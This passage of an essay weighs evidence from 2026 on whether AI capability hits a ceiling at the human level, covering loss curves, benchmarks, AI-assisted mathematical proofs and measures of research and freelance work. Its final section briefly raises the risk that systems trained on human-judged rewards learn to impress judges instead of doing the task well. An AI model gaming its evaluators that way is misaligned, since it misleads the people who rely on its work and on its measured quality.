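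A test's ceiling is easy to mistake for a limit on ability. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so nobody can get much above 93 per cent without cheating, and scores flattened because they were close to that limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure as models improve.

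### The acceleration of 2026

Companies rarely reveal how their models' loss has changed. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did so in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported log-perplexity, another name for the loss, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. When the company began using a model at about 0.76, that model started solving, one after another, open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

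These changes sound small. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent on average (a geometric mean), and 0.76 means about 47 per cent. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be or how low the loss can go.

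Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, instead of nearly three years at the old rate. The estimated speedup depends on how one draws the trend lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

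The jump does not necessarily mean that progress will continue at this speed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes most of it to catching up. gw says OpenAI failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, and when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect at once. Anthropic's loss fits this explanation, because it had kept falling before 2026 and its decline sped up less markedly that year. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to help from AI, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

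The flat stretch before the jump is at least as relevant to the question of a ceiling. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The curve was falling steeply within months, though someone looking at it in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that it was close to its floor. This was a stall of the kind in Ord's list, which ended when the methods improved. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may partly be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI's sample of code is small.

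Models also became much more capable during the stall. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and explained why loss is a poor basis for a limit on AI development. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models attempt tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability index combines results from many tests.

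| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o1 and o3 had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was worse at solving problems. Three Claude models with nearly the same loss (prediction error) also had different scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

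Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. He thinks better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than extra computation has, although he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This weakens the simplest version of the five-step argument. Language models have improved a good deal without a proportional increase in levels or units, so their progress is only partial evidence about the effect of size.

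Reinforcement learning has not raised every ability equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models appeared. The exception is the measure based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

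### New mathematics

An open problem is a good test of whether the human level is a barrier, because no person has solved it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane. Three points can form three such pairs, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four points can form five. Erdős conjectured that for very large numbers of points, the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

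An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, 80 years after Erdős asked the question (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). The model produced the proof, but people posed the problem and chose it as a test, and nine outside mathematicians checked the result.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as air and water. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven problems for which it offered a million dollars each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blowup is possible when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case that the prize rules allow. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the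 proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it.

How much of the idea came from people is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects who deserves credit and how much the agents found on their own, but not whether the theorem is true.

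Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on 20 November, when they released a proof of blowup with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Terence Tao discusses both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The three mathematicians relied heavily on AI, so these are joint achievements, and nobody can say exactly how much the people and the machines each contributed.

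The same month, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. At one line a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 145 years to read the first version and about eight months to read the second. Machines may therefore remove some of the obstacles to understanding that they create.

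The five-step argument is about capability, and a system that solves problems that generations of experts could not has exceeded the human level at solving them, even if the machines won by numbers rather than by thinking better. If 10,000 agents all worked for 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours in total, or 440 working years. That is more than any one mathematician could give a problem, but not obviously more than the whole profession had given this one. The agents may also have tried many more routes than people would have had the patience for. Either way, the claim that neural networks face a barrier at the human level is false in chess and in at least some of the hardest parts of mathematics.

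### AI research and paid work

Progress in AI research matters more to Good's argument than progress in chess. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested an important part of research, choosing which experiments to run. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same separate coding agent ran them throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. Compared with the best expert attempt at each task, the model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. The efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

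This trend can't continue for long on a fixed set of tasks, though harder tasks would leave more room for improvement. Suppose the best expert needs 23 experiments to reach an answer and the model needs 10. After four more doublings, which would take a year, the model would need less than one. It could then improve only by using smaller experiments or by working out the answer from what is already known.

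A test from earlier in 2026 showed how quickly returns can shrink. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. METR's very uncertain estimate was that each 1 per cent cost roughly $2,500 in human labour, so the models were competitive with people only on small budgets. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the models' ideas usable in principle, though many were not very original. Newer models might do better, but most of the easy savings are gone.

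AI has had a larger effect inside the companies that develop it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with much of the report and noted METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

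Ordinary paid work is a broader test. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at that time succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

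The increase is very large, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten, in the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A person who could do that mathematics could probably learn to do most freelance jobs, but machine abilities are much more uneven, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel emphasised. The index also cannot measure ability above the human level, because an agent gets the same credit for equalling the professional as for beating them.

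Success on a test can also overstate how useful a system is. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems taken from real software projects, and a program checks whether each solution passes. In a March 2026 item in its *Notes*, METR reported that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions it asked them to review.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar complaint about forecasts based on task horizons. A task horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Naam compared the 80%-success horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for real work by their own staff. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At those ratios, a system with an inferred horizon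 of 40 hours would have a horizon of about one hour on real work. Naam says the gap has been growing, so the faster progress seen on benchmarks may not carry over fully to messy work.

### Tasks without checkable answers

In most of the fields where machines have advanced furthest, a computer can easily tell whether an attempt succeeded. The rules of chess determine who has won, Lean checks whether a proof is valid, and a test program shows whether software runs. Reinforcement learning can then use millions of attempts and reward only the good ones. For a novel, a diplomatic strategy or a policy whose effects take ten years to appear, the reward has to come from somebody's opinion. A system trained on such rewards may learn to impress the judges instead of doing the task well.

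Writing may be an example. In the same newsletter that describes breakthroughs "everywhere", thezvi calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at it. That is one critic's opinion, and it is hard to tell whether progress is levelling off, partly because there is no agreed measure of writing quality.

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence so far that progress extends beyond tasks with automatic checks. People judge its projects, and scores still rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. But those judges could compare each project with a professional's finished work. No such example would exist for work better than the best humans can do, so judges would find it harder to recognise an improvement, and engineers would find it harder to train a system to make one. People have learned to write well without an automatic judge, so this is a weakness in present training methods and not a known ceiling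 on what machines can do.
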